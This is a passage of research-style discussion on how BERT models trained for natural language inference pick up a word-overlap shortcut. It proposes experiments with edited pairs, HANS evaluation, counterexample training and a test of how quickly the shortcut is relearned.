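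Ravuru and Srivastava kept GPT-4o's edited pairs out of training to use them for testing. Someone could test BERT models trained on HANS-like templates or on subject-object swaps with the same pairs. If such a model scored well on HANS but its confidence still fell whenever an edit lowered the overlap of an entailed pair, the training would have corrected one kind of error and left the model using overlap. The experiment would also need the control with equally difficult wording.

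Kumar and colleagues suggest a stronger form of counterexample training as an alternative to erasure. The developer makes pairs of inputs that differ only in the unwanted feature and trains the model to give both the same vector. They argue that, with good pairs, this would not remove information the task needs, but that its success depends on how varied the pairs are. For word overlap, a pair could be an entailed hypothesis and a paraphrase of it that shares no words with the premise.

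Another test would measure how quickly the shortcut returns after further training on data without counterexamples. A brief search found no such relearning test for NLI. It would need a comparison model, because an ordinary pretrained BERT also picks up the shortcut from a few examples. One could take a counterexample-trained model and a model that had only ever seen overlap-balanced data, train both on the same MNLI pairs with the natural counterexamples removed, and measure their accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs every few hundred steps. If the first model lost its accuracy much sooner from a similar starting point, some of the old shortcut probably survived in its weights.
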